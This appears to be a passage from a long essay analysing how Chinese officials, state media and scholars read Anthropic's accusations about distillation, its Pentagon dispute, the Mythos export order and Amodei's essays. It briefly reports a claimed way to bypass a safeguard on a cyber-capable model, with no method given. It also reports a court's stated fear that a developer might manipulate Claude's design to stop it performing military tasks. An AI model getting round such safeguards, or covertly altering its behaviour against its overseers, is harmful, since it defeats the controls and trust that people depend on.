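The comparison has weaknesses. By July there was a famous new model and a threat of sanctions. Mao's February briefing also came just after a nine-day holiday and within a day of Anthropic's announcement, so she may have had no prepared answer. But Guo Jiakun took only a day to reject the Kratsios memo and tell Washington to "stop technological coercion" (Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026)).

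About a week after brushing off the question about Anthropic, Mao was asked about reported Pentagon talks with AI companies on tools for scouting Chinese power grids. She replied that the US had long been "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026)). That story also involved American AI companies, but the Pentagon was in charge.

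There are several counterexamples, and they run in both directions:

- At the same February briefing, Reuters asked about a Trump official's claim that DeepSeek had trained a model on banned Nvidia chips. Mao said she was not familiar with that either, and referred to China's known position on chip exports. The official was unnamed, which may have made the claim easier to wave away.
- On 16 July the state broadcaster CCTV asked about an article in The Economist that called Chinese open-source AI a trap, and Lin answered (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026)). The Economist is not a government. A question from CCTV, though, is probably one the ministry was happy to take.
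- In September 2026 the ministry rejected Anthropic's report on alleged China-linked activities as a smear, and Guo responded, however vaguely, to Amodei's essay.

The last is the strongest evidence against the pattern, because Anthropic was the author both times. Perhaps the ministry began to take Anthropic more seriously once Washington was repeating the company's accusations. But it had not started answering American companies in general. On 9 September, Mao still said she was "not familiar with the specifics" when AFP asked about an American security firm that said it had built a tool to break into WeChat accounts (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026)).

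Liu Bin's remark is hard to interpret. As an assistant foreign minister, he outranks a spokesperson, and by blaming "some countries" he attributed the fuss to governments. But he spoke three days before Bessent's threat, so he can't have been answering it. The ministry's own account of his speech, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), doesn't mention distillation, which makes the remark weak evidence of a settled position.

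Ministries tend to reply only to governments, though not always. This tendency is also weaker evidence than it seems of whether they think a company speaks for Washington. Anthropic can't impose sanctions, so a ministry that believed it was speaking for Washington might still wait to reply until Washington acted.

### The newspapers and scholars

Writers outside the ministries said more about the companies. In *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown*, researchers at Fudan University wrote that a dispute among developers had become "a focus of coordinated action across the U.S. government and industry". Companies seek government protection, they argued, because training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and that money no longer buys an advantage if a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply. The government, they wrote, uses the vagueness of the word "distillation" to turn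 a technical matter into a political one.

This is better than most readings that find two motives, because the researchers say what each motive explains. They also rightly pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though fierce rivals, had begun to coordinate by sharing information about distillation through an industry body set up for safety research.

They went too far in saying that American industry and government had reached a consensus that distillation is theft. They themselves reported that both Kratsios and Anthropic accepted legitimate distillation. The start-ups that the commerce ministry later cited wanted to keep using Chinese models, which also shows that American industry was not united.

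The Fudan paper's argument about double standards is also weak. The paper cites Cursor, an American coding company that built a product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic was complaining about access it had forbidden. A fairer example is Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up that trained its first model partly on data generated by Kimi K2.5. That is distillation in the ordinary sense, although nobody has said it involved fake accounts.

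Two days before the Fudan paper, the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, had focused on Washington. Its article *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) described "a coordinated push within U.S. political circles" to stigmatise Chinese AI and create a rationale for sanctions. The prediction about sanctions was a good one. As evidence of coordination, the reporters relied on the claim that a House committee had introduced a bill against distillation on the same day as the memo, but Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced it eight days earlier. They mentioned the accusations by OpenAI and Anthropic only to rebut them, and didn't ask whether the politicians had got the idea from the companies.

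Neither expert, as quoted in Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (22 July 2026), mentioned the American companies' part in the accusations, or that Anthropic had been asking Washington to punish Chinese developers. Zhou Mi, who works at a research institute under the commerce ministry, blamed "anxiety among certain US politicians" and a hegemonic mindset. The ministry gave much the same explanation five days later. Xiang Ligang contrasted innovation and markets with political interference, and said that American companies benefit from Chinese models.

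A commentary that month on the website Guancha.cn blamed the companies instead. Citing Chinese internet users, it complained that closed American labs "charge a premium and lobby for restrictions" and then call others thieves. This was the harshest reading of the companies' commercial motives on this issue, while the expert closest to the commerce ministry blamed politicians.

### Do company claims forecast policy?

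A Chinese developer who read Anthropic's February 2026 accusation as a warning of sanctions would have been right to prepare for them. That doesn't mean Anthropic was speaking for the government. An accusation can come before a policy because the government planned both, because the company persuaded the government, or because the company and the government were reacting to the same event.

The evidence is weakest for the first. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March, seven weeks before Kratsios took up the company's complaint. If the government had arranged the complaint, it would have been punishing a company that was acting on its behalf.

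There is more evidence that the companies persuaded the government. Sacks relied on OpenAI's evidence, and the State Department named the same three companies that Anthropic had named. Anthropic also took its accusation against Alibaba to White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The federal advisory, issued 90 days after the date of Anthropic's letter to the senators, included Alibaba. But the government also had its own sources. When Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, he included details about its use of Nvidia servers in Thailand, which Anthropic could hardly have learned from Claude's account records.

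Chinese successes probably explain some of the timing, since the first accusations followed DeepSeek's R1 and the threat of sanctions followed Kimi K3. Washington also didn't wait for every company to complain in July. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was "too early to tell" whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's. Kratsios was talking about Anthropic's models, however, so Anthropic may still have been the source of the accusation.

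The companies' claims were also an imprecise guide to US policy. The White House memo came almost 15 months after OpenAI's first statement but two months after Anthropic's. In between, according to Axios reporting relayed by the Global Times, officials who worried about harming innovation had blocked draft rules against Chinese open-source models, and some of those officials later left. A reader in Beijing who expected quick action in early 2025 would have been wrong for more than a year, and the policy changed partly because White House staff did. In July 2026 the administration was still defending open-weight models, so the claims about theft were not a sign that a general ban was coming.

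The larger problem is that this sequence attracts attention because it ended in policy. A fair test would consider everything American AI companies have asked Washington to do about China, including requests that failed, such as OpenAI's proposal for three tiers of countries and Amodei's call for a slower pace.

These few cases suggest a narrower rule, that a company's claim is a useful early sign of American policy when it accuses a Chinese company and asks Washington to punish that company, but a poor one when the action requested would also restrain American companies. Anthropic's request that Congress close the loopholes in chip controls would test this rule, because the change is aimed at Chinese developers but would reduce Nvidia's sales.

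## State coercion: the readings of Anthropic's conflicts with Washington

In April 2026, the White House took up Anthropic's complaint about Chinese copying, eight weeks after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. That order is the hardest event to reconcile with the view that American AI companies speak for their government. Many Chinese writers who held that view kept it, and treated Anthropic's quarrel with Washington as proof that the American state always gets its way.

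The dispute also makes state coercion a serious explanation for what Anthropic says and does, so it matters whether the company changed its position after the government threatened it.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic willingly supplied the military. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contract still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the account in a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to add an "any lawful use" clause to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept one.

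*Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation* (Yao and Li, 2026) described two threats behind the deadline. The Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from federal business, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to requisition Claude and modify it. Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, according to the think tank CFR.

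The next day Trump banned Claude from all federal agencies and gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth's announcement, reproduced in the forum post *Department of War*, barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal notice in March was much narrower. Amodei said it affected only customers who used Claude directly under Pentagon contracts, according to a summary on daily.dev.

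Shortly after the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. By May, Google, Microsoft and several others had similar agreements. The Pentagon had previously used the supply chain label only for foreign adversaries such as Huawei, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not have the label.

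Anthropic sued in March, and the courts have since reached different conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended both the ban and the label on 26 March, and in August she found the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But the Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a second law, from 2018, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision two to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

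Anthropic has so far beaten the label under one law but lost under the other. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse thought the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

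The US government tried to coerce Anthropic, but the company kept its two limits, which is strong evidence that it doesn't simply follow Washington's orders.

### What Chinese commentators made of it

Few people in China sympathized with Anthropic. Six months earlier, it had barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, and now its own government was treating it like Huawei. ChinaTalk found that irony was the most obvious reaction on Chinese social media.

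Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveyed articles on social media and in official and semi-official outlets a few weeks into the dispute. The American think tank gave no count and named only one of the Chinese commentators it quoted. Its survey therefore shows which arguments were circulating, but not how common each was or how much authority it carried. Four themes stand out:

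- Anthropic had promoted the idea of a Chinese AI threat in Washington, and then Washington restricted Anthropic on national security grounds.
- American AI companies want to be both vital to national security and free to set their own ethical limits, and they can't have both.
- A company may choose whether to work with the military, but it can't tell the military how to use AI in war.
- If the US government can compel access to American AI, nobody has much reason to trust it.

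The named commentator, the researcher Gao Lingyun, said that "so-called 'national security'" had become a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests. He also argued that national security loses its moral force as a justification when a government can define it arbitrarily. At least in Judge Lin's view, Gao was right that the Pentagon stretched the term. But his account treats companies only as tools of the government, whereas Anthropic was in trouble because it had refused to comply.

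Sun Chenghao, the former CICIR researcher now at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, was more interested in how other companies would react. He said in *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026) that punishing firms for keeping safeguards encourages the industry to put contracts before constraints. He also thought many users care about such limits when they choose a product. He took Anthropic's limits seriously and was mostly concerned with getting countries to agree on human control over the most dangerous weapons.

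Yang's report appeared in the state newspaper China Daily, which wrote of Anthropic's "principled stance". The praise is surprising because Anthropic is hostile to China, but it was also a convenient way to criticise the Pentagon.

Three weeks later the same newspaper published *AI dispute reveals US hegemony* (Liu, 2026). In it, He Yun of Tsinghua's Belt and Road Institute said that Washington may call any corporate behaviour a "risk" if it departs from American military or geopolitical goals. She said Washington readily sacrifices freedom when it conflicts with those goals. Earlier in the article, Liu reported that an American judge had blocked the government's action on free-speech grounds, but neither He Yun nor the other expert, as quoted, took the ruling into account.

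The commercial and semi-official coverage that ChinaTalk collected focused more on the split itself. The Paper, a state-affiliated news site, described it as Silicon Valley against Washington and noted that more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The business site TMTPost wrote that the power struggle between Silicon Valley and Washington had finally become public.

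36Kr, a technology news site, came closest to attributing something Anthropic had said about China to pressure from Washington. It called the company's report on Chinese distillation a lobbying document, timed for the Pentagon negotiations and meant to win a contract dispute by invoking the China threat. Pressure from the Pentagon might explain why the report appeared when it did, one day before Hegseth's ultimatum. But it probably doesn't explain the complaint itself, because Anthropic had already named distillation as a danger the previous September, and tracing the accounts must have taken some time.

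Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the website Guancha.cn, attributed both of Anthropic's quarrels to Amodei's belief that highly capable AI is dangerous in anyone's hands if nothing constrains it. It argued that he therefore draws red lines "in both directions", against Chinese developers and against the Pentagon. This explanation fits the facts better than Gao's. Researchers at Fudan later objected that Anthropic's two limits mainly protect Americans. That is true of the limit on surveillance, but the contract's limit on autonomous warfare also applied abroad.

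### Does talk of national security give the state control?

Much of the commentary that the Atlantic Council collected rests on one argument:

1. AI companies tell Washington that their technology is vital to national security, because they want contracts, favourable rules and protection from Chinese competitors.
2. Washington comes to see AI as a strategic asset, partly because the companies say so.
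3. A government claims more control over a strategic asset than over an ordinary product.
4. When a company and the government disagree about how to use AI, the government therefore wins, and the company has helped it to win.

The first step of the argument is largely right. Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and OpenAI used similar reasoning in its proposals to the White House. The companies' motives are harder to establish, but the rest of the argument holds even if they were sincere.

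The second step is weaker, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to value AI. Yao and Li cite a report that Claude helped with intelligence and simulation in a raid aimed at Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A military that uses a model in its operations already knows that the model matters. Anthropic got a ban because it refused a demand, while OpenAI, which had talked about national security at least as much, got a contract.

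On the third step, the government did claim more control, but it relied on laws that existed before Anthropic did. Its two threats also contradicted each other. Requisitioning Claude implies that the military needs it, while the risk label implies that it is too dangerous to keep. If the argument were right, the Pentagon would have requisitioned Claude, but it chose the label and so gave up the technology.

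The fourth step goes too far. The government decided what it would buy, as any customer can, and it also harmed Anthropic, which said in its lawsuit that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. But Anthropic kept its limits, won one of its two cases and became more popular. Yang reported that Claude had topped Apple's App Store and that the company's annualised revenue had reportedly jumped.

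In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever a model reached certain danger thresholds. Some Chinese commentators also cited this concession as proof that state priorities always beat company ethics. But the Pentagon's demand concerned the use of Claude, not pauses in training, so competition with other developers seems a likelier reason.

The evidence better supports Sun's narrower claim that the government doesn't need to defeat a company that refuses its terms if competitors see the punishment and comply. By May, eight companies had agreed to provide their AI to the Pentagon for "lawful operational use". But some might have agreed anyway, since none is known to have been threatened as Anthropic was.

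### The charge of compelled access

American officials often warn that laws such as the National Intelligence Law require Chinese companies to help the army and intelligence services if asked. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its ownership ban. Chinese commentators asked why anyone should trust American AI, given that Washington had threatened to take Claude by law.

The commentators had a point, because the threat to use the Defense Production Act closely resembles the power that Americans attribute to Beijing and weakens any claim that American AI is safe from the American state. But Washington never carried out the threat, and Anthropic could refuse in public, sue the government and persuade a judge. The commentators gave no example of a Chinese company doing the same.

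Many of them also made a second argument that undermines the first. ChinaTalk found Chinese observers saying that China had settled the matter years ago, because nobody there had ever thought AI companies could set limits on military use. If so, the objection about compelled access is a valid criticism of Washington, but it can't be used to defend Chinese products because it applies to them with more force.

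If Washington can force a company to hand over its model, these writers should also have considered whether it can force the company to say hostile things about China. Apart from 36Kr, they hardly did. They kept treating Anthropic's hostility to China as its own, which is probably correct, since the company had been hostile long before the Pentagon threatened it.

### Claude Mythos Preview: advertisement, weapon or national asset

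In April 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, in a programme called Project Glasswing. By June about 150 organisations, including NATO, had access.

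A commentary in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, called this a high-stakes bet on Anthropic's idea of responsible AI and said nobody yet knew whether the judgment was right. Other commentaries were more certain but disagreed about what Mythos was.

In their June paper on Anthropic's call for a pause, Fudan University researchers treated the company's warnings about cyberattacks mainly as marketing, writing that they "ultimately" support its branding. Yet the same paper cites reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, kept using Mythos despite the ban, and that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help. CEPA, another American think tank, called this a "telling contradiction". An intelligence agency with its own skilled hackers would be unlikely to do this if Mythos were only marketing, so its abilities were evidently real, even if it was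 also good publicity.

Chinese security experts seem to have reached that conclusion quickly. By late April the South China Morning Post was describing a shift from scepticism to concern, according to The Unvarnished AI Gazette's *From scepticism to concern* (2026). In June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and then promoted his own company's answer to it in the same speech, as Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) reported. Chinese critics accuse Anthropic of doing the same, warning of dangers in order to sell the remedy.

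Chinese officials may have been worried too. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that they privately feared Washington would turn the model into an offensive weapon. That is hard to check, and Stan's later report of the commerce ministry's reply to Amodei's essay looks unreliable. But if the August report is right, officials believed what Anthropic said about Mythos while Chinese scholars were calling it branding.

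The third view, that a model like Mythos is a national asset, comes up mostly when people discuss what China will do with its own. Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, said in June that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In a ChinaTalk podcast, Matt Sheehan and the technology writer Kevin Xu discussed why a Chinese version of Project Glasswing would start with ministries and state-owned companies. They also discussed a Reuters report that Chinese ministries were considering export controls on model weights. If Beijing imposes them, it will be treating its best models much as Washington treated Anthropic's in June.

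### The June access order

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, along with the more capable Mythos 5. It limited who could use Fable 5 and how. In Shen's article *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*, experts said these limits would obstruct Chinese laboratories. Anthropic withdrew part of its plan after AI researchers around the world objected. Within days the US government imposed a much wider restriction.

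The order came on 12 June in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei. According to Anthropic's public notice, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, the order suspended access to both models for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

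Reuters obtained the letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports Lutnick's stated concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic said it had received no details, but understood that the government knew of a way to bypass a safeguard that stopped people from using Fable 5 to find software flaws. The two accounts are compatible, since foreign spies could use such a method.

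Anthropic could not easily sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a Commerce Department letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune (2026)). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models (quoted in Willison (2026)). The company had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days.

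This time coercion worked. Anthropic obeyed at once and later accepted conditions, though it argued publicly that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same thing. It would be wrong to read the shutdown as Anthropic's own policy, although the ownership ban nine months earlier had been the company's choice.

The order also took little from China, at least formally, because Anthropic already refused to serve customters there. It mainly hurt Anthropic's American and allied customers and its own staff. *The U.S. government prohibits foreigners from using Fable 5* (Xiong, 2026), a report from Tencent's technology news service, accurately described a rare confrontation between government and enterprise. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), published in China Daily, compared the order to Cold War tactics and described Washington's "tightening grip" on advanced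 AI. Washington eased the restrictions four days after the article appeared, but only after winning concessions.

Fudan University's Yao and Guo used the order to restate the argument about national security. They read Amodei's policy essay, published the day before the order, partly as an attempt to repair relations with Trump. In their view, the order then showed that a company that relies too heavily on state power may itself become subject to that power when the state expands it.

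They also noticed that Amodei had proposed banning only the "domestic use" of fully autonomous weapons, which is narrower than the limit in Anthropic's Pentagon contract. If he narrowed it to placate Trump, this would be the best evidence that pressure had changed Anthropic's position on military AI. But he was proposing a national law, and Anthropic was still in court over its refusal to drop the wider limit from its own contract.

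The June order supports the argument better than the Pentagon dispute does, because here the government actually took control of who could use a commercial product. There is also some evidence that Anthropic's own warnings contributed. The Financial Times found that 5 in every 1,000 words Anthropic published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). If GPT-5.5 really had the same ability, something other than ability must explain why the government restricted only Anthropic. The reason could equally be the warnings or the quarrel with the Pentagon, and comparing two companies can't show which.

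### Did the conflicts change later readings?

If the conflicts had changed how Chinese writers read Anthropic, they should afterwards have been slower to treat its statements as the US government's. Some later commentary does distinguish the company from the government, but mostly according to which of them had just acted.

| Text (2026) | What prompted it | Whose purposes it stressed |
|---|---|---|
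| Yao and Li, 28 February | The federal ban | Both, in a fight over who defines AI safety |
| Liu, 31 March | A court ruling on the ban | Washington's |
| Tang and Hu, 20 May | Anthropic's policy paper | Anthropic's |
| Fudan University, 17 June | Anthropic's call for a pause | Anthropic's |
| Wang and Zhang, 26 June | The access order | Washington's |

These writers looked to the government to explain its actions and to Anthropic to explain its publications. This was sensible and shows that they could tell the two apart, but not that they had learned anything from the conflicts. Tang and Hu attributed Anthropic's policy paper to commercial interest less than three months after the ban. The ban may have made it easier to see the company as separate from the state, but Trump's visit to Beijing could also explain their choice.

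A change in interpretation is easiest to trace at Fudan's centre for AI governance, because Yao Xu worked on all three of its papers. In February he and Li called the dispute a "direct confrontation" with the Trump administration. By 17 June, Yao and four colleagues were presenting it as a "core element of the firm's safety narrative", treating Anthropic's refusal as another example of branding and its red lines as cover for its military work.

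This reading has some support. Even before the dispute, the Chinese research firm Weijin had called safety a "powerful commercial moat" for Anthropic, meaning an advantage that competitors can't easily copy, and Claude gained users after the ban. But Amodei couldn't have known on 26 February that it would. He faced the loss of all Anthropic's federal business and possibly the seizure of its product. A company that only wanted a reputation for safety could have found a less risky way to get one.

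The CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian went further at the end of August, writing that people now associated Anthropic with "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". Two days earlier, Kelley had reported Judge Lin's ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company in a dispute that began partly over surveillance. But the account was referring to a different kind of surveillance. It cited a warning China's industry ministry had issued more than a month before, that Anthropic's programming tool could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent. As the account described it, the warning concerned a product flaw and didn't mention Washington.

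Two weeks later, the Global Times commentary on Amodei's September essay placed him in the pro-Trump "technology right". Chinese writers had noticed and enjoyed the Pentagon dispute, but few used it to interpret what Anthropic said next.

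## Sincere belief: how technology media and AI researchers read the labs

In January 2026, about a month before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the risks of advanced AI. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party had a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". The next day AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, published an earnest summary for readers in mainland China and described Amodei as "gentle and elegant".

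State media rarely suggest that the heads of American AI labs mean what they say. On this view, Amodei warns about AI because it frightens him, and he supports chip controls because he doesn't want an authoritarian government to have the most powerful AI. Chinese technology media come closest to reading him this way, though they often leave out what he wrote about China.

### Sixty-one articles on four essays

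Duff studied this coverage for *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. He collected mainland sources, including WeChat posts, financial news and threads on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, that discussed four Western essays, and analysed 61 of these sources. All four essays predict that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will arrive within a few years.

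| Essay | Authors | Main argument | Mainland articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher with a hedge fund | The US should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
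| "AI 2027" | Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, independent forecasters | The US and China race to superintelligence | Over 20 |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Amodei | Powerful AI brings several kinds of risk, and people can defend against them | Over 20 |

Only Amodei runs a leading AI lab. "Superintelligence Strategy" also had one current and one former company executive among its authors, but the other two essays came from people outside the companies. A little under half of the articles therefore show how Chinese writers treat company leaders, while the rest show how they treat ideas about AI.

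Duff classed 85 per cent of the articles as neutral, meaning that the writer took no position on the essay's content. Only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. The gap is large, but it is based on few articles, about 12 of 20 and 4 of 22, judging by the totals.

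A neutral summary doesn't show that its writer thinks Amodei is sincere, since a journalist can explain his argument faithfully while privately assuming that he wants to raise Anthropic's valuation. The figure does show that most of these writers thought the essays worth explaining without first telling readers whose interests the essays served. Global Times commentaries usually begin by telling readers that.

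Duff doesn't explain how he searched for the articles or decided which to include, so it is unclear how well they represent Chinese coverage. He also doesn't compare them with coverage of the same companies' bans, accusations or lobbying. A writer who is neutral about an essay on the future of humanity may be much less neutral about a ban on Chinese customers. AI Frontiers published the study in May 2026, before the summer's arguments over Kimi K3 and Amodei's call for a slowdown.

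State-affiliated coverage was limited. The Paper covered "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". Duff concluded that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI at the time. That seems reasonable for the spring, and the lack of such a narrative helps explain why technology writers had so much room for their own interpretations.

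### What the editors cut

Some of the articles that Duff examined removed a word and others a whole theme:

- An article from the outlet 硅星GenAI discussed the misuse of AI "for seizing power" in general terms, where Amodei had written about the Chinese government.
- A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".
- AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" without any of the events involving China.
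- The financial site Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the party as a threat.

Duff thinks individual writers and editors most likely chose to make the cuts. The original essays are freely accessible in mainland China, and some articles directly discuss the passages on China, which would be odd if the state had ordered the cuts. He also suggests that readers are more interested in technology than in geopolitics.

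The second explanation works for short summaries, which have to leave something out. It doesn't work for Wall Street News, which printed almost an entire essay and saved little space by removing one paragraph. It also doesn't explain why a translator would write "large state entities" instead of "CCP", since the change wouldn't make the text any less boring. Self-censorship explains those two cases much better. Some editors may also have wanted readers to take the warnings about AI seriously, and expected an attack on their government to make that less likely.

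The gap between the two most popular essays may have a simpler cause. "AI 2027" tells the story of a race between the United States and China, so a writer can hardly summarise the plot without mentioning the race. Amodei's essay covers several kinds of risk, so an editor can cut the references to the party and still have a coherent text. His essay is also riskier to print in full because it names the party as a danger.

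*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* analyzes nine news items, forum discussions, videos and blogs, and proposes that censorship patterns might reveal how the Chinese government thinks about the race to superintelligence. If Duff is right about who made the cuts, the patterns mostly reveal what editors fear. Those fears may track the government's views, but probably with a delay and some exaggeration.

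Not every editor made such cuts. ChinaTalk's host expected the interview with Amodei not to circulate in China. But according to ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, some WeChat accounts published full translations, including Amodei's views on export controls. *Anthropic CEO阿莫代最新访谈*, published by the business site Huxiu (虎嗅) in June 2026, relayed another interview with his criticism of China left in. It reported that he thinks authoritarian rule combined with AI would produce a dystopia, and that he has kept arguing for chip controls even though big technology companies have invested in Anthropic. A short note warned readers that his remarks had never been very friendly to "the great Eastern power" and that they should judge for themselves.

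### Judging half of an argument

These cuts affect which motives readers attribute to Amodei, because they remove his stated reason for wanting chip controls, which is his fear of what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI. Readers of a cut translation see a scientist who worries about all of humanity, then learn from the news that he lobbies to keep chips from Chinese companies. Greed or a hidden political purpose is then an obvious explanation. Someone who reads the full essay may find his opinion of the Chinese government insulting or wrong, but can see that he has stated it openly for years, which is some of the best evidence that he means it.

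So the cuts may at first make Amodei look kinder than he is and later make him look more cynical. Nobody seems to have tested this. A test would need to give some readers the full essay and others a cut version, then ask both groups why they think he supports chip controls. A Taiwanese blog has a bilingual copy of the essay with the English next to the Chinese, so its readers can check for missing passages.

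The Global Times commentary on Amodei's September essay instead emphasized the measures against China. Someone who knew him only from that commentary and a cut translation of the January essay would have seen both parts of his thinking, but not how he connects them.

### Zhang on conviction

Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk thinks Chinese observers have trouble recognizing American sincerity even when they read the original sources. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), published on 18 September, argues that political analysts in Beijing "look to balance sheets and polls" to explain why American executives, technologists and politicians act as they do. These analysts follow the same Twitter feeds, blogs and papers as American policy thinkers, but look for evidence of a coordinated plot against China. In her view, they often miss the "wholehearted convictions and internecine conflicts" behind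 American policy, though their methods aren't wrong.

She traces the convictions to two groups. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to reason out how to do the most good and that shaped much of the American debate about AI risk. The other is people in Washington who see AI as a way to secure America's place in the world. She writes that the two groups may find each other strange company but have united around some deep beliefs. She doesn't claim that ideology explains everything, and adds that no trillion-dollar business gets built without attention to profit.

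Her most vivid evidence is a conversation that summer in Seoul, on the sidelines of ICML, a machine-learning conference. She explained Amodei's worldview to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. As she put it, "One (democracy) plus one (AGI) equals two (export controls against China)." He was baffled and asked, "It's this straightforward?" He then added, "Then … nothing else?"

The anecdote is telling, but it is weak evidence. It concerns one man, who works with AI researchers and isn't a political analyst in Beijing. He was also reacting to Zhang's summary, which leaves out Amodei's fear that people will lose control of AI. Many Americans would probably also have asked whether there was nothing else.

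Other Chinese commentary partly supports her. Fudan researchers did what she describes when they explained Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms as branding. But Cai Cuihong discussed the companies' disagreements in detail, and Xinzhi Observatory attributed Anthropic's quarrels with both China and the Pentagon to Amodei's beliefs.

The legal scholar Zheng Ge is harder for Zhang to explain. In *4700亿美元蒸发后，美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), an interview with 文化纵横 (Beijing Cultural Review), he described an American reaction to Kimi K3 that divided hawks from pro-business moderates in politics, and large developers from start-ups in the industry. More than 70 companies signed a letter against banning Chinese open models, and Anthropic was not among them. Zheng concluded that the dispute was really about how the AI industry divides its profits. He focused on financial interests, as Zhang would predict,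 but in doing so he noticed the infighting.

Zheng also took American beliefs seriously, but he didn't distinguish enough between them. He argued that accelerationism, the anti-democratic "dark enlightenment" and effective altruism all treat technology as an independent force and politics as something that merely slows it down. That describes the first two fairly well, but it describes Amodei poorly, since he has asked the government to require safety tests and to limit the pace of AI.

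Zhang attributes the analysts' suspicion to a conspiratorial worldview from the Maoist decades. That may be part of the reason, but people without that history make the same mistake, as OpenAI's Chris Lehane did about DeepSeek.

### The engineer who wouldn't trust Anthropic

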